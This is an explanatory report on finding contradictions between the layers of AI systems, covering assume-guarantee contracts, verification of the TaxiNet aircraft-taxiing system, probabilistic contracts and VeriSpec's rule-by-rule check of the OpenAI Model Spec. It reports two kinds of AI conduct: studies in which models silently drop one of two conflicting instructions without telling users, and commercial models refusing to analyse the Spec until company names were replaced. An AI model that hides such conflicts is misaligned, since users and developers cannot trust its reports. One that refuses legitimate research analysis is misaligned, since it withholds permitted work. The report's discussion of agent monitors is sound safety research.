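# Checking whether the layers of an AI system contradict one another

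## What it means for two layers of an AI system to contradict each other

An AI system that the public uses usually combines several parts, called layers. A company's website chatbot, for example, combines a language model from a supplier with the company's own instructions, software tools that the model can operate, and checks on what the model does. Each layer has its own job and often its own maintainers, and other layers rely on it. Two layers contradict each other when they require things that cannot both happen. This can occur even when each layer works exactly as its makers intended, and it often produces no error message.

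Take a shop whose customer-service agent can issue refunds. It has seven layers:

- the behaviour rules, or model specification: the model developer's written account of how its models should behave
- the model itself, which reads the conversation and produces the next message or action
- the system prompt: the shop's standing instructions, including its refund policy, placed before the customer's messages
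- the tool description: the name, input format and text from which the model decides whether and how to call the refund tool
- the tool code, which moves the money
- the monitor: a program that compares the agent's actions with a rule while the agent runs, and can block them
- the application around all this, which handles logins and shows the customer what happened

Different people look after these layers. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot of this kind, where one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, a client's developer adds safety filters and company knowledge, and users adjust it further. Each party generally sees and controls only its own portion. In the shop example, quite possibly nobody has read all seven layers side by side.

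### Contradictions, errors and differences of wording

Two rules contradict each other if a situation can occur in which both apply and no behaviour satisfies both. Logicians call such rules jointly unsatisfiable. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition in a form a checker can use. Each rule has a precondition P, which determines when it applies, and a postcondition Q, which determines what the system must then do. Rules 1 and 2 are inconsistent if there is a feasible situation s, called the witness, in which P₁(s) and P₂(s) both hold but no behaviour meets both Q₁(s) and Q₂(s).

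Suppose the shop's system prompt requires the agent to refund any damaged item within the same conversation, but the tool code rejects refunds above 100 dollars unless a supervisor has approved them, which takes a day. A broken lamp that cost 150 dollars is a witness to the contradiction, because the agent cannot refund it in the same conversation. A team that tests only with items that cost 100 dollars or less, such as a 40-dollar lamp, will miss the contradiction. If the shop sells nothing above 100 dollars, there is no contradiction until someone adds a product that costs more.

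A contradiction differs from a plain error, such as a model misreading a delivery date and refusing a valid refund. In that case, the rules allowed the correct behaviour, and the error can be fixed in one layer. In the case of the broken lamp, the problem remains even if every layer works flawlessly.

A precedence rule can resolve some apparent conflicts. If a system prompt allows refunds for 30 days and a customer demands one after 60, the shop's instruction outranks the customer's. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions this way, so Xie and colleagues count only clashes between rules of equal rank. They also read each rule together with its exceptions and worked examples, which often resolve a clash between the bare statements. Other layers of the stack may have no such ranking. If a tool's description and its code disagree, the code prevails because it is what runs, not because someone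 decided that it should.

Differences in vocabulary can look like contradictions, and they can also hide them. *Semantic Consistency in Model-Driven Development* (Liu, Tyszberowicz and Beckert, 2026) gives an example from car braking in which mechanical engineers write "pedal effort", electronics engineers write "measured pedal force" and software engineers write "reported pedal force". Using three names for one quantity is harmless by itself, but if one requirement limits that quantity to between 0 and 300 and another to between 400 and 500, no value satisfies both. A checker that treats the names as separate quantities will miss this conflict, so it has to identify the synonyms before it compares the numbers.

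Two layers can also agree and both be wrong. The shop's system prompt and tool code may both cut off returns after 30 days while the terms of sale allow 60. Comparing the two layers with each other will not reveal the error, so someone has to check them against the terms of sale.

### Four comparisons

The method of checking depends on what the checker compares with what.

Two written layers can contradict each other even if each is sensible alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* for developers includes a policy for a retail agent, under which a customer returning an order must confirm the payment method that will receive the refund. The guide also includes a general passage for making agents more persistent, which tells the agent to proceed on the most reasonable assumption instead of asking people to confirm it. If a developer pasted this passage into the retail policy and a customer returned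 a kettle without saying where the refund should go, the policy would require the agent to ask and the added passage would tell it not to. Elsewhere the guide advises that payment tools should have a lower threshold for asking the user, and adding an exception like that would resolve the contradiction.

The text in an AI system can contradict the code. For example, a refund tool's description might ask for an amount in dollars while the code reads the number as cents. If the model enters 40, the customer receives 40 cents. A static check, which is done without running the system, can find this contradiction if the checker reads both files.

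**A stated rule can contradict the model's behaviour.** The same retail policy forbids the agent to write to the customer in the same turn as a tool call. Yet OpenAI trained GPT-5 to announce plans and progress around its tool calls, and a sample output in the guide has a message and a call in one response. Reading these documents can only raise the suspicion of a conflict; runs are needed to show whether the model follows the policy or its training. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) examined recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7, and found a breach of this kind of rule in 97 to 99 percent of the runs that a benchmark had counted as successes. A single breach may be a slip, but a rate that high shows that the model's habits conflict with the policy.

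**Layers written for an old model can contradict a new one.** The makers of the code editor Cursor had a prompt that urged the model to gather information thoroughly. It worked well with earlier models, but GPT-5 already gathers information readily, and the prompt led it to run repeated, needless searches on small tasks. The shop could have the same problem if its prompt told the agent to double-check every order and a new model did so five times, until the application's time limit ended the session before the refund. This would be a regression, meaning a loss after an update, even though nobody had edited the prompt or the time limit. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that descriptions of what components expect from each other should carry version numbers and change along with the model.

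### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers of cars and aircraft have long had to fit together parts from different suppliers, and one of their tools, the assume-guarantee contract, can also be applied to the layers of an AI system. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues observe in *Contracts for System Design* (2018) that a designer who works on one layer typically relies on hidden assumptions about the others, and that unwritten assumptions can't be checked against the real properties of those layers. An assume-guarantee contract puts the assumptions in writing. It is a pair (A, G), where A is what a component may assume about its surroundings and G is what it must deliver when A holds.

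Xiao and colleagues give a refund agent such a contract. The assumption A is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee G is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The agent satisfies the contract if each of its possible behaviours either satisfies G or occurs when A does not hold. This means its set of behaviours is contained in G ∪ ¬A, which *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) expresses as the component satisfying A ⇒ G.

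The agent can therefore pay out any sum and still satisfy its contract if the policy service returns bad output. This helps in assigning responsibility, because the fault lies with the service, but it also means that a system can fail while its components keep their contracts.

A single contract is *consistent* if some component could satisfy it, and *compatible* if some environment could meet its assumption. A contract that unconditionally requires every session both to include a refund and to include none is inconsistent, because no component can satisfy it. A contract that assumes an order is delivered and cancelled at the same time is incompatible in a shop where each order has exactly one status, because no environment can supply such an order.

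When one component feeds another, two layers contradict each other if the first component's guarantee doesn't cover the second's assumptions. Suppose the model's contract guarantees that every refund call names an existing order and an amount no higher than the order's price. The tool code assumes this and also that the customer has confirmed the refund. If the model calls the tool without asking the customer, it has kept its contract, but the tool's assumption is false and the tool still issues the refund.

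*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents software that does this bookkeeping. It uses the first component's guarantees to satisfy as many of the second component's assumptions as possible. Any that remain become assumptions the combined system makes about the outside world. In this case, the combined system assumes that somebody else obtains the confirmation. Pacti can also take a contract for the whole system and one for the existing part, and compute the most permissive contract for the missing component, using an operation called the quotient. In the shop, the missing component might be a monitor that blocks any refund call without a confirmation on record.

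### Rules about the order of events

Many refund rules are about the sequence of steps, so a checker needs a trace, which is an ordered record of what the system did. A trace might show that the system looked up the order, asked for confirmation, issued the refund, and sent a message. Temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic for writing rules about traces. "Always" means at every step from now on, "eventually" means at this step or some later one, and "until" means that one condition holds up to the moment when another comes true.

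The example in Xiao and colleagues combines "until" and "always": no refund may be made until there is approval, and refunds must always be at most 42 dollars. If the agent has approval and proposes a refund of 50 dollars, nothing later in the session can undo the breach, so a monitor built from the rule can stop the call before any money moves. If a rule requires every refund to "eventually" lead to a confirmation message, the monitor can't detect a breach until the session ends, because the message may still come. In the standard reading of "until", the approval must actually arrive, so a session in which the customer only asks about opening hours breaks the refund rule. To allow such a session, the rule must be "either no refund at all, or none until approval".

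Contradictions are also easier to miss when rules concern the order of events. Suppose one rule requires a message at some point after every refund, and another requires the agent to stay silent once a refund has gone out. A checker that searches for any trace obeying both rules will find one, because a session without a refund satisfies both. The search has to be limited to traces in which the refund happens, which is why the definition of a contradiction includes both rules' preconditions.

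### Why contradictions stay hidden

A language model that receives incompatible instructions generally writes a fluent answer, whereas conventional software often stops when its parts do not fit. For example, a function that expects a number and receives a word will usually crash. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested five models with eight pairs of opposing roles, placing both roles of a pair in one system prompt with equal authority. When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72 percent of answers. While doing ordinary tasks under the same prompts, they declared it in only 22 percent of answers and gave no hint of it in 42 percent. In 45 percent, the model followed one role and dropped the other.

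One pair, the buyer's interest against the seller's, is close to the refund agent's position. For that pair, 48 percent of the answers took the buyer's side outright and 14 percent took the seller's. Based on these numbers, a shop that gave its agent both roles would have a policy that favours buyers, even though nobody chose it.

These were small and mid-sized models, but He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much the same in larger ones in *ConInstruct*. They added a conflicting demand to otherwise coherent requests, such as an email of exactly five sentences that must also have at least ten. With one or two conflicts in the request, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5 percent of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user most often, but only in 45 percent of cases, even though it was good at spotting conflicts when asked to look for them. All of these models now have successors,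 which may well alert users more often. According to OpenAI, contradictory instructions also make GPT-5's work slower and poorer, because it spends reasoning on trying to reconcile them.

In both experiments, the model received both instructions. When a tool's description disagrees with its code, the model normally receives only the description, so even a perfectly candid model would have no contradiction to report.

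### Why testing each part is not enough

Neumann and Singh find that audits of language-model systems tend to examine either the model or one component, such as a safety filter, in isolation, or the finished application largely as a black box. Audits of isolated parts miss effects that arise only in combination, while black-box audits may detect a problem but often can't show why it happened or which components were involved. Their example is an imagined chatbot for employees' mental health. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a classifier flags a crisis. A passing complaint can then become a formal workplace case even if no component malfunctions.

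They argue this but don't measure how often such things happen. Older engineering experience is consistent with their argument. In a 2008 industry survey that Benveniste and colleagues cite, 63 percent of integration and testing tasks in the car industry ran late, compared with 44 percent of software development tasks.

It also helps to test the whole application, but a test finds a contradiction only if it happens to contain a witness, such as the lamp for 150 dollars. People can't compare every statement with every other because there are too many pairs. In general, n items form n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the shop's seven layers form 21, but each layer may hold hundreds of statements. Xie and colleagues extracted 405 rules from the OpenAI Model Spec alone, and these form 81,810 pairs. After a change to one of the seven layers, six of the 21 comparisons must be repeated.

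Checking every pair of rules can still miss a contradiction among three. Suppose the shop no longer requires the agent to give refunds within the same conversation and sets three other rules: the agent must refund damaged goods within a week, must ask a supervisor before it issues any refund above 100 dollars, and must never contact a supervisor. For the broken lamp at 150 dollars, the agent can follow any two of these rules but not all three. It can ask and then refund if there is no ban on contact, refund without asking if there is no duty to ask, and refuse the refund if there is no duty to refund.

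With so many comparisons to make, researchers leave much of the work to software. Two measures describe how well it performs: precision, the share of reported faults that are real, and recall, the share of real faults that it reports. On a collection of 571 agent records, 301 of them labeled unsafe, Xiao and colleagues' monitor reached a precision of 97.0 percent and a recall of 87.0 percent. It caught roughly 260 unsafe records, missed about 40 and raised about eight false alarms. For the Model Spec, Xie and colleagues confirmed five of 13 reported inconsistencies, a precision of 38.5 percent. The checker's recall is unknown because nobody has a full list of the inconsistencies in the document.

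## Aircraft taxiing by camera: proving that perception and control fit together

The strictest way to check whether two layers fit together is to prove that they do. A proof needs an exact model of at least one layer and an exact description of what passes between the two. A shop would struggle to write these for its refund agent, but Boeing's experimental system for steering an aircraft along a taxiway is easier to describe because its layers exchange only a few numbers. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used this system to calculate which mistakes the camera layer can make without the steering layer taking the aircraft off the taxiway.

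### The system and the proof rule

The system has four components, which run in a loop:

- The camera photographs the taxiway ahead.
- TaxiNet, a neural network with 24 layers, turns the picture into two numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees.
- The controller reads the two numbers and picks one of three commands: go straight, turn left or turn right.
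- The aircraft moves, in a way that a model of its dynamics describes, and the camera takes the next picture.

The safety property P requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line. Its heading must also stay within 35 degrees of the line, because the aircraft would be hard to manoeuvre from a sharper angle.

The researchers can write the controller and the dynamics as tables of states and steps. They can't do this for the camera and the network. Nobody can list every picture that rain or low sun might produce, and proof tools for neural networks handle only networks of modest size. So they divide the system into M₁, the controller and dynamics, and M₂, the camera and network, and connect the halves with a rule:

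If ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

Here M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two halves running together. ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ means that any system that contains M₁ and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies P. ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ means that M₂ satisfies A without any assumption. In contract terms, A is what the steering side assumes and the camera side must guarantee.

Engineers usually have to guess the assumption A. A guess that is too strict rules out networks that would have been safe, and one that is too lenient makes ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ false. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead compute the *weakest* assumption, which a perception component satisfies if and only if the complete system is safe. The computation uses only M₁ and P, so a team could do it before training a network.

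### Computing the weakest assumption

The researchers first checked M₁ with perfect perception and found no errors, so the controller and dynamics do not endanger the aircraft by themselves. They then allowed the readings to take any value at any step, however wrong. From there the algorithm has five steps:

1. Combine the controller and dynamics with an error state, which the system enters when the aircraft breaks either limit. Hide every event that does not cross the interface between M₁ and M₂. What remains visible is the aircraft's true positions and the network's readings.
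2. Work backwards from the error state. If a state leads to an error through a hidden event or an update of the true position, mark that state as an error too, because perception has no way to prevent what follows. Each error is now attached to the last reading that could have avoided it.
3. Merge all the states that the system could be in after the same sequence of visible events. If any of them is an error, treat the merged state as an error.
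4. Add a catch-all state for sequences that M₁ never produces. The assumption places no restriction on these.
5. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it.

What is left is a small machine that accepts exactly those sequences of readings that keep the aircraft safe.

### Which misreadings are safe

The coarsest version of the model has three positions (left of the line, centre, right of the line) and three headings (left, straight, right). "Centre" covers 2.7 metres on either side of the line, and "straight" covers almost 12 degrees on either side. The controller responds to the nine possible readings as follows:

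| Position in the reading | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right of the line | go straight | turn left | turn left |

In the model, a turn from a straight heading also moves the aircraft one position sideways. If the aircraft is already heading left or right, going straight moves it one position further that way, and turning the opposite way straightens it out. Turning further in the same direction exceeds the 35-degree limit.

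The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. Suppose the network outputs "left of the line, heading right" at every step. Both estimates are wrong, but the controller steers straight, as it would after a correct reading, so the aircraft stays on the line for ever.

Suppose the network outputs "centre, heading left" once and then reads correctly. The controller turns right, which puts the aircraft right of the line and heading right. The next three readings produce two left turns and then a right turn, which bring the aircraft back to the centre. But if the network outputs "centre, heading left" twice in a row, the second right turn breaks the heading limit. "Centre, heading straight", which was the correct reading one step earlier, would be just as bad after the first mistake, since going straight would take the aircraft over the edge of the taxiway.

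Whether a misreading is safe therefore depends on where the earlier ones have put the aircraft. It can reach seven of the nine combinations, and the assumption has one state for each:

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Safe readings, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | any | 9 |
| Centre, heading left | straight, right | 6 |
| Centre, heading right | straight, left | 6 |
| Left of the line, straight | straight, right | 6 |
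| Right of the line, straight | straight, left | 6 |
| Left of the line, heading left | right | 3 |
| Right of the line, heading right | left | 3 |

Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the computation with finer position scales but kept the three headings. They used a model-checking tool called LTSA on a MacBook Air.

| Position intervals | Possible readings | States in M₁ | States in the assumption | Seconds |
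|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 15 | 261 | 13 | 0.126 |
| 7 | 21 | 495 | 19 | 0.098 |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.143 |
| 31 | 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.397 |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.919 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.529 |

With n position intervals, the assumption always has 3n − 2 states, which is the number of position-heading pairs minus the two that the aircraft can't reach (far left while heading right, and far right while heading left). M₁ grows much faster. Going from 51 to 101 intervals roughly quadrupled its states and made the computation 28 times slower, so the method would eventually become impractical with a more detailed aircraft model. The size of TaxiNet doesn't affect any of these figures.

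### From assumption to tests and a monitor

This settles ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and leaves ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, the claim that the camera and TaxiNet satisfy the assumption. The researchers consider a formal proof of that claim infeasible. In a forerunner of the method, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu studied a network that advises drones on avoiding collisions and found 177 regions of its input space in which it provably avoids some or all wrong answers. But that network had five inputs, whereas a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values.

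Even without a proof, the assumption can be used to test the network. For each true position, a second algorithm lists the readings that would not lead to an error. If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres right of the line and heading more than 11.66 degrees to the right, three of the nine readings are acceptable. A tester can run the network on a picture taken from a known position and check whether the reading is on the list. This is more lenient than ordinary accuracy testing because it allows misreadings that do no harm. The researchers prove that a network whose readings are always on the lists satisfies the assumption. They left training and testing a network this way for later work, but their industrial partner uses the lists to help write requirements.

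The lists are also stricter than the assumption itself, which is useful because a network can satisfy the assumption while ignoring the camera. In an extreme case, a network that always outputs "centre, heading straight" satisfies the weakest assumption, because the modelled aircraft starts on the line and nothing pushes it off. The proof rule would then certify the aircraft as safe. The same network would fail the check against the lists at the first picture of an aircraft near the edge and heading outwards.

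The assumption can also be used as a runtime monitor, which follows the readings through the small machine and aborts the operation when a reading would lead to an error. The monitor can't check the aircraft's true position, because the system doesn't have that information and relies on the network to estimate it. The researchers therefore computed a version of the assumption that refers only to readings. Such a version is generally more restrictive, but in this model it isn't, because the starting point is fixed and each command has exactly one result, so the readings alone determine where the modelled aircraft is.

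To see how often the monitor would intervene, they used misreading rates from 11,108 test images, following the method of *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). A probabilistic model checker confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either limit. But by their listed rates, TaxiNet mistakes a straight heading for a left one 30 percent of the time. Multiplying the rates gives about an 8 percent chance that the monitor aborts within two steps of a perfectly centred start. Over longer runs, the chance approached certainty for both versions of the network they examined, though more slowly for the more accurate one. The guarantee holds within the model, but a system that aborts this often would be of little use at an airport.

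The monitor also has a weakness that the proof can't reveal. It in effect uses dead reckoning, working out the aircraft's position from past commands without ever measuring it. If a gust of wind moves the aircraft sideways, the monitor's estimate doesn't account for the shift. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the wider difficulty of building a safeguard without AI when it generally has to perceive the vehicle's surroundings.

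### ScenicProver: contracts with probabilities

A contract of this kind is either satisfied or broken, so if a network breaks it, as TaxiNet almost certainly would in a long run, the contract doesn't show how unsafe the aircraft is. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) attaches probabilities to contracts instead. The software starts from a program that describes a range of scenes, such as roads with different weather and traffic. A simulator turns each scene into a trace, and the software checks whether the trace satisfies the contract. The aim is to find a lower bound p on the probability that a random trace satisfies the contract, along with a confidence c that the bound is correct.

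An engineer can supply evidence by running simulations, writing a proof or assuming a figure, for example from a manufacturer's data sheet. For simulations, a standard statistical formula converts the number of passes into a bound. If all n simulations pass, the bound at confidence c is (1 − c)^(1/n). A proof counts as p = 1 once the proof checker Lean has verified it. When two components work together, the software combines their bounds into p₁ + p₂ − 1, since in the worst case their failures never coincide. The combined confidence is c₁ × c₂, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent.

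The main case study is a car that has to stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three. The study assumes the manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate when the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. If both conditions hold, two of the three measurements are accurate, so the median must be accurate whatever the camera does. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean. Both conditions hold in 35 percent of the scenes, and the other 65 percent needed eight hours of simulation.

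The bound for perception was 95.59 percent. The researchers assumed 99 percent for the brakes, so the bound for the whole car was 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59 percent, with 99.8 percent confidence. Eight hours of simulation over all the scenes, without the sensor guarantees, gave 91.55 percent, a figure the combined method passed within 15 minutes.

However, the published logs suggest that the better bound may rest on a false assumption. Outside the guaranteed conditions, 197 of 3,643 valid runs (5.4 percent) broke the perception contract. If perception never failed inside those conditions, the failure rate over all scenes should be about 3.6 percent. The simulations over all scenes had 220 failures in 3,594 valid runs (6.1 percent), and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The simulated sensors may sometimes have broken their guarantees in conditions where the combined method assumed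 the guarantees held and ran no simulations.

In the other case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. None of the simulated flights failed, so the bounds depend only on the number of scenes. With 1,752 simulated flights, the bound is 0.001^(1/1752), or 99.61 percent, at 99.9 percent confidence. The combined method simulated 1,738 flights and counted another 1,980 scenes as passes because a proof covered them, which raised the bound to 99.81 percent.

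Both case studies are simplified, and neither contains a neural network. The car's "camera" takes the true distance from the simulator and adds random noise. Vin and colleagues point out that the bounds apply only to the simulated system, and they leave the difference between simulation and reality for future work.

### Does a new network need only its own contract rechecked?

Contracts could reduce the work of updating a system. Vin and colleagues write that after an update, only the changed components need new tests or proofs. Zheng and colleagues expect the same if the new component satisfies the same contracts and preserves the meaning of the data it passes on.

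For the taxiing system, the promise largely holds when the network changes. The assumption was computed from the controller and dynamics alone, so it still applies to a new TaxiNet, and the team only has to test the new network against the lists of acceptable readings. The promise does not hold when the controller changes. Suppose a new controller turned left after the reading "left of the line, heading right". The misreading that was always harmless under the old controller would now cause the aircraft to break the heading limit at the second step. The team would have to recompute the assumption, which takes seconds, and then test the unchanged network against the new lists.

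In *ScenicProver*'s car example, the camera has no contract of its own, so replacing it means repeating the simulations of the whole perception system outside the guaranteed conditions. The proof for the guaranteed conditions still applies, because it holds for any camera. If the controller is replaced, the old simulation-based bound for perception no longer strictly applies under *ScenicProver*'s definitions, even if the perception system is unchanged. That bound refers to the mix of situations that the complete car gets into, and a controller that brakes later changes that mix. A proof that covers every possible trace does not have this problem.

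Even when only the network changes, three things can break the promise.

**The model of the world may be too coarse.** In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of the bright images but only 53.87 percent of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that an aircraft without a monitor breaks a limit within 40 steps, given at least a 90 percent chance that it starts centred and straight. This probability was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 0.307, which is too high for bright light and too low for the dark. A team that approved a new network based on pooled images could miss that it had become worse in the dark.

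A more detailed model helps only to the extent that it matches the real system. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera and network with a "perception surrogate" and computes bounds on every reading the surrogate can produce. The resulting guarantee applies to the real camera and network only if the surrogate matches them. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) notes that guarantees of this type depend on rigid assumptions, such as bounded errors or a single known distribution.

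**The system may be unable to check the assumption while it runs.** A typical perception contract says that the reading will be within some distance of the true value, but the true value is not available on the road. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, get around this by inverting the contract. Given a reading, their software estimates all the true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. They tested this in 45 simulated driving scenarios in which a car with camera-based cruise control had broken its safety limits. The correction kept the car safe in 33 and lengthened journeys by only 2.8 percent on average. They attribute the 12 failures to inverted contracts that did not fully match the perception network's real behaviour. Another neural network had learned those contracts from data, so a team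 that replaces the perception network has to learn and check them again.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of research on systems that combine software and machinery, found that safety guarantees seldom come with explicit assumptions about perception, so there are often none to observe. Many analyses seem to assume that sensing is accurate.

**The meaning of the data may change.** Suppose the old network counted headings to the right as positive, but the new one counts headings to the left as positive. The output is still two numbers in the permitted range, so it passes a format check. But when the aircraft is right of the line and heading right, the controller now receives "right of the line, heading left". The controller therefore steers straight, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

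Zheng and colleagues warn about errors like this, which fit the syntax of an interface but invalidate the reasoning that follows. Testing the new network against its contract will catch the reversed sign if the test pictures are labelled by the old convention. If the developers supply pictures labelled by their own convention, the network can pass every test with the sign still reversed.

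## The OpenAI Model Spec: finding rules that cannot both be followed

A language model's behaviour rules are written in English and cover anything a user might ask. Nobody can list every situation they apply to, so a proof like the one for the taxiing aircraft is not feasible. Researchers have instead looked for contradictions by checking the text rule by rule and by observing what models do when rules conflict. Both kinds of study have used the OpenAI Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how the models behind ChatGPT and its developer services should behave. It covers refusals, honesty, tone and code formatting, among other things.

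### What the authority levels settle

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts its rules into five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

- Root: rules that nobody can override, mostly prohibitions
- System: rules that only OpenAI can change, through its own messages to the model
- Developer: defaults that companies building on the model can change
- User: defaults that users or developers can change by an explicit instruction
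- Guideline: defaults that give way even to a hint, so that a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has already lifted the guideline against swearing

Instructions in a conversation also have a level, which depends on who wrote them. The shop's system prompt in the refund example counts as developer-level, because the Spec uses "system" only for messages from OpenAI. If a developer sets up a maths tutor to give only hints, a pupil who demands the full solution still gets only hints.

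When two messages at the same level conflict, the later one wins. This helps when a user changes their mind, but it can't settle a conflict between two sections of the Spec, because they aren't messages and neither is later than the other. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. For the other four levels, there is only a general instruction to look for conflicts and resolve them according to higher authority and overall purpose, which doesn't determine which of two equal rules wins. Exceptions and worked examples settle many particular conflicts. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it strives for rules that are fully consistent with one another.

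### Why VeriSpec keeps the rules in English

In October 2026, Xie and colleagues published VeriSpec, a method for finding pairs of rules at the same level that cannot both be followed. They applied it to the Model Spec edition of 18 August 2026.

Xie and colleagues argue that translating the rules into formal logic, so that a solver could search for contradictions, would lose the difference between "may", "should" and "must", along with defaults, exceptions and soft obligations. For example, the Spec says that code meant for use should "typically" run without syntax errors. Translating this as "all such code runs" would make the rule stricter than it is, and leaving it out would mean the solver couldn't check it. Some logics have separate symbols for duties and permissions, but someone still has to decide which symbol fits each sentence, and a mistake there can create a contradiction or hide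 one. Doing this by hand for a whole specification would take experts a long time.

VeriSpec therefore leaves the rules in English and uses a language model as the checker. Its results are less certain than a solver's, because a solver's answer follows from its formulas, while a language model's prose argument has to be assessed by people.

### From a long document to 32 groups of rules

Commercial models often refused to analyse the Spec in depth when it named OpenAI and its products, so the researchers first replaced those names with invented ones. The rest of the preparation has four steps.

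1. Mark every rule. The Spec already contained 279 short codes that mark individual clauses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, added 126 more, which makes 405. A sentence counts as a rule if it prescribes behaviour specifically enough for a reader to judge compliance. "The assistant may refuse" counts, because it grants a permission, but "the assistant may encounter errors" does not.
2. Give each rule a fixed form (t, A, P, Q), where t is the code, A the authority level, P the precondition and Q the postcondition. There are 190 rules at root level, 15 at system, 5 at developer, 87 at user and 108 at guideline level. Each rule also keeps its context C, meaning the examples, definitions, exceptions and advice on trade-offs that a reader needs to interpret it.
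3. Assign topics. Several AI agents independently proposed topics such as "output format adherence" and "transformation fidelity", and the researchers refined these into 45. As a test, they hid the Spec's cross-references from the agents. Pairs of rules linked by a cross-reference turned out to share a topic about seven times as often as random pairs.
4. Form groups. Sorting by level and topic gave 113 groups, many with only one or two rules. The software merged small groups with related ones at the same level, using shared rules, cross-references and common examples as signs of a relation. This left 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules.

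Grouping saves a great deal of work. Of the 81,810 possible pairs, only 27,589 consist of two rules at the same level. Thirty-two groups of at most 26 rules can contain no more than 10,400 pairs, so in at least 17,000 same-level pairs, the two rules were never in the same group. Most of these pairs probably involve rules about unrelated behaviour, but the checker would have missed any contradictions among them.

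### What the checker has to show

The checker, Claude Opus 5, looks for contradictions that have a witness s, and the full definition adds authority and context to the conditions on P and Q. Two rules i and j are inconsistent if

∃s: Aᵢ = Aⱼ ∧ Pᵢ(s, Cᵢⱼ) ∧ Pⱼ(s, Cᵢⱼ) ∧ UNSAT(Qᵢ(s, Cᵢⱼ), Qⱼ(s, Cᵢⱼ))

Here Cᵢⱼ is the combined context of both rules, and UNSAT means that no response satisfies both postconditions in that context. For each conflict it reports, the checker must give a concrete witness, argue for UNSAT, and explain why the context does not resolve the conflict.

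Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a request to add explanatory comments to a piece of code and return only the code. Suppose the code doesn't run because it lacks a colon. The Spec's rule on text transformations forbids changing anything the user or developer did not ask to change, but under another rule, code that somebody will run should have no syntax errors. The model must therefore break the first rule by inserting the colon or the second by returning code that doesn't run. It can't point out the error in a separate message either, because under the Spec, transformed output that a program will consume should come without commentary. The checker argued that no passage gives either rule priority.

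That last step is open to dispute. In a worked example from the October 2025 Spec, a developer asks for type labels in a function that is meant to find the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug that makes it return zero if all the numbers are positive. OpenAI marks the answer that leaves the bug in place as correct and the answer that fixes it as a violation. The example favours leaving code alone, although the buggy function runs and code with a missing colon does not. The word "typically" in the other rule also leaves room for exceptions. A reader could reasonably conclude that the model should return the broken code and that doing so breaks neither rule.

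### Five confirmed reports and what they cost

The checker examined each of the 32 groups five times. These 160 requests produced 17 reports, and the researchers merged duplicates to get 13 distinct candidates. Two reviewers judged every candidate independently, discussed their disagreements, and confirmed five. The model calls cost $55.62, or $11.12 per confirmed inconsistency. The researchers also tried GPT-6 Astra as the checker, which produced similar findings at a higher price.

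To find out which parts of the method matter, Xie and colleagues compared it with five simpler versions. All of them used Claude Opus 5 and had five attempts.

| Version | How it works | Reported | Confirmed | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectAgent | A coding agent searches the whole document | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 |
| DirectPrompt | One prompt contains the whole document | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 |
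| SectionText | The checker reads the original text section by section | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
| SectionGroup | The checker reads extracted rules, grouped by section | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| PlainDetect | Same 32 groups, but no required witness or arguments | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec | Full method | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 |

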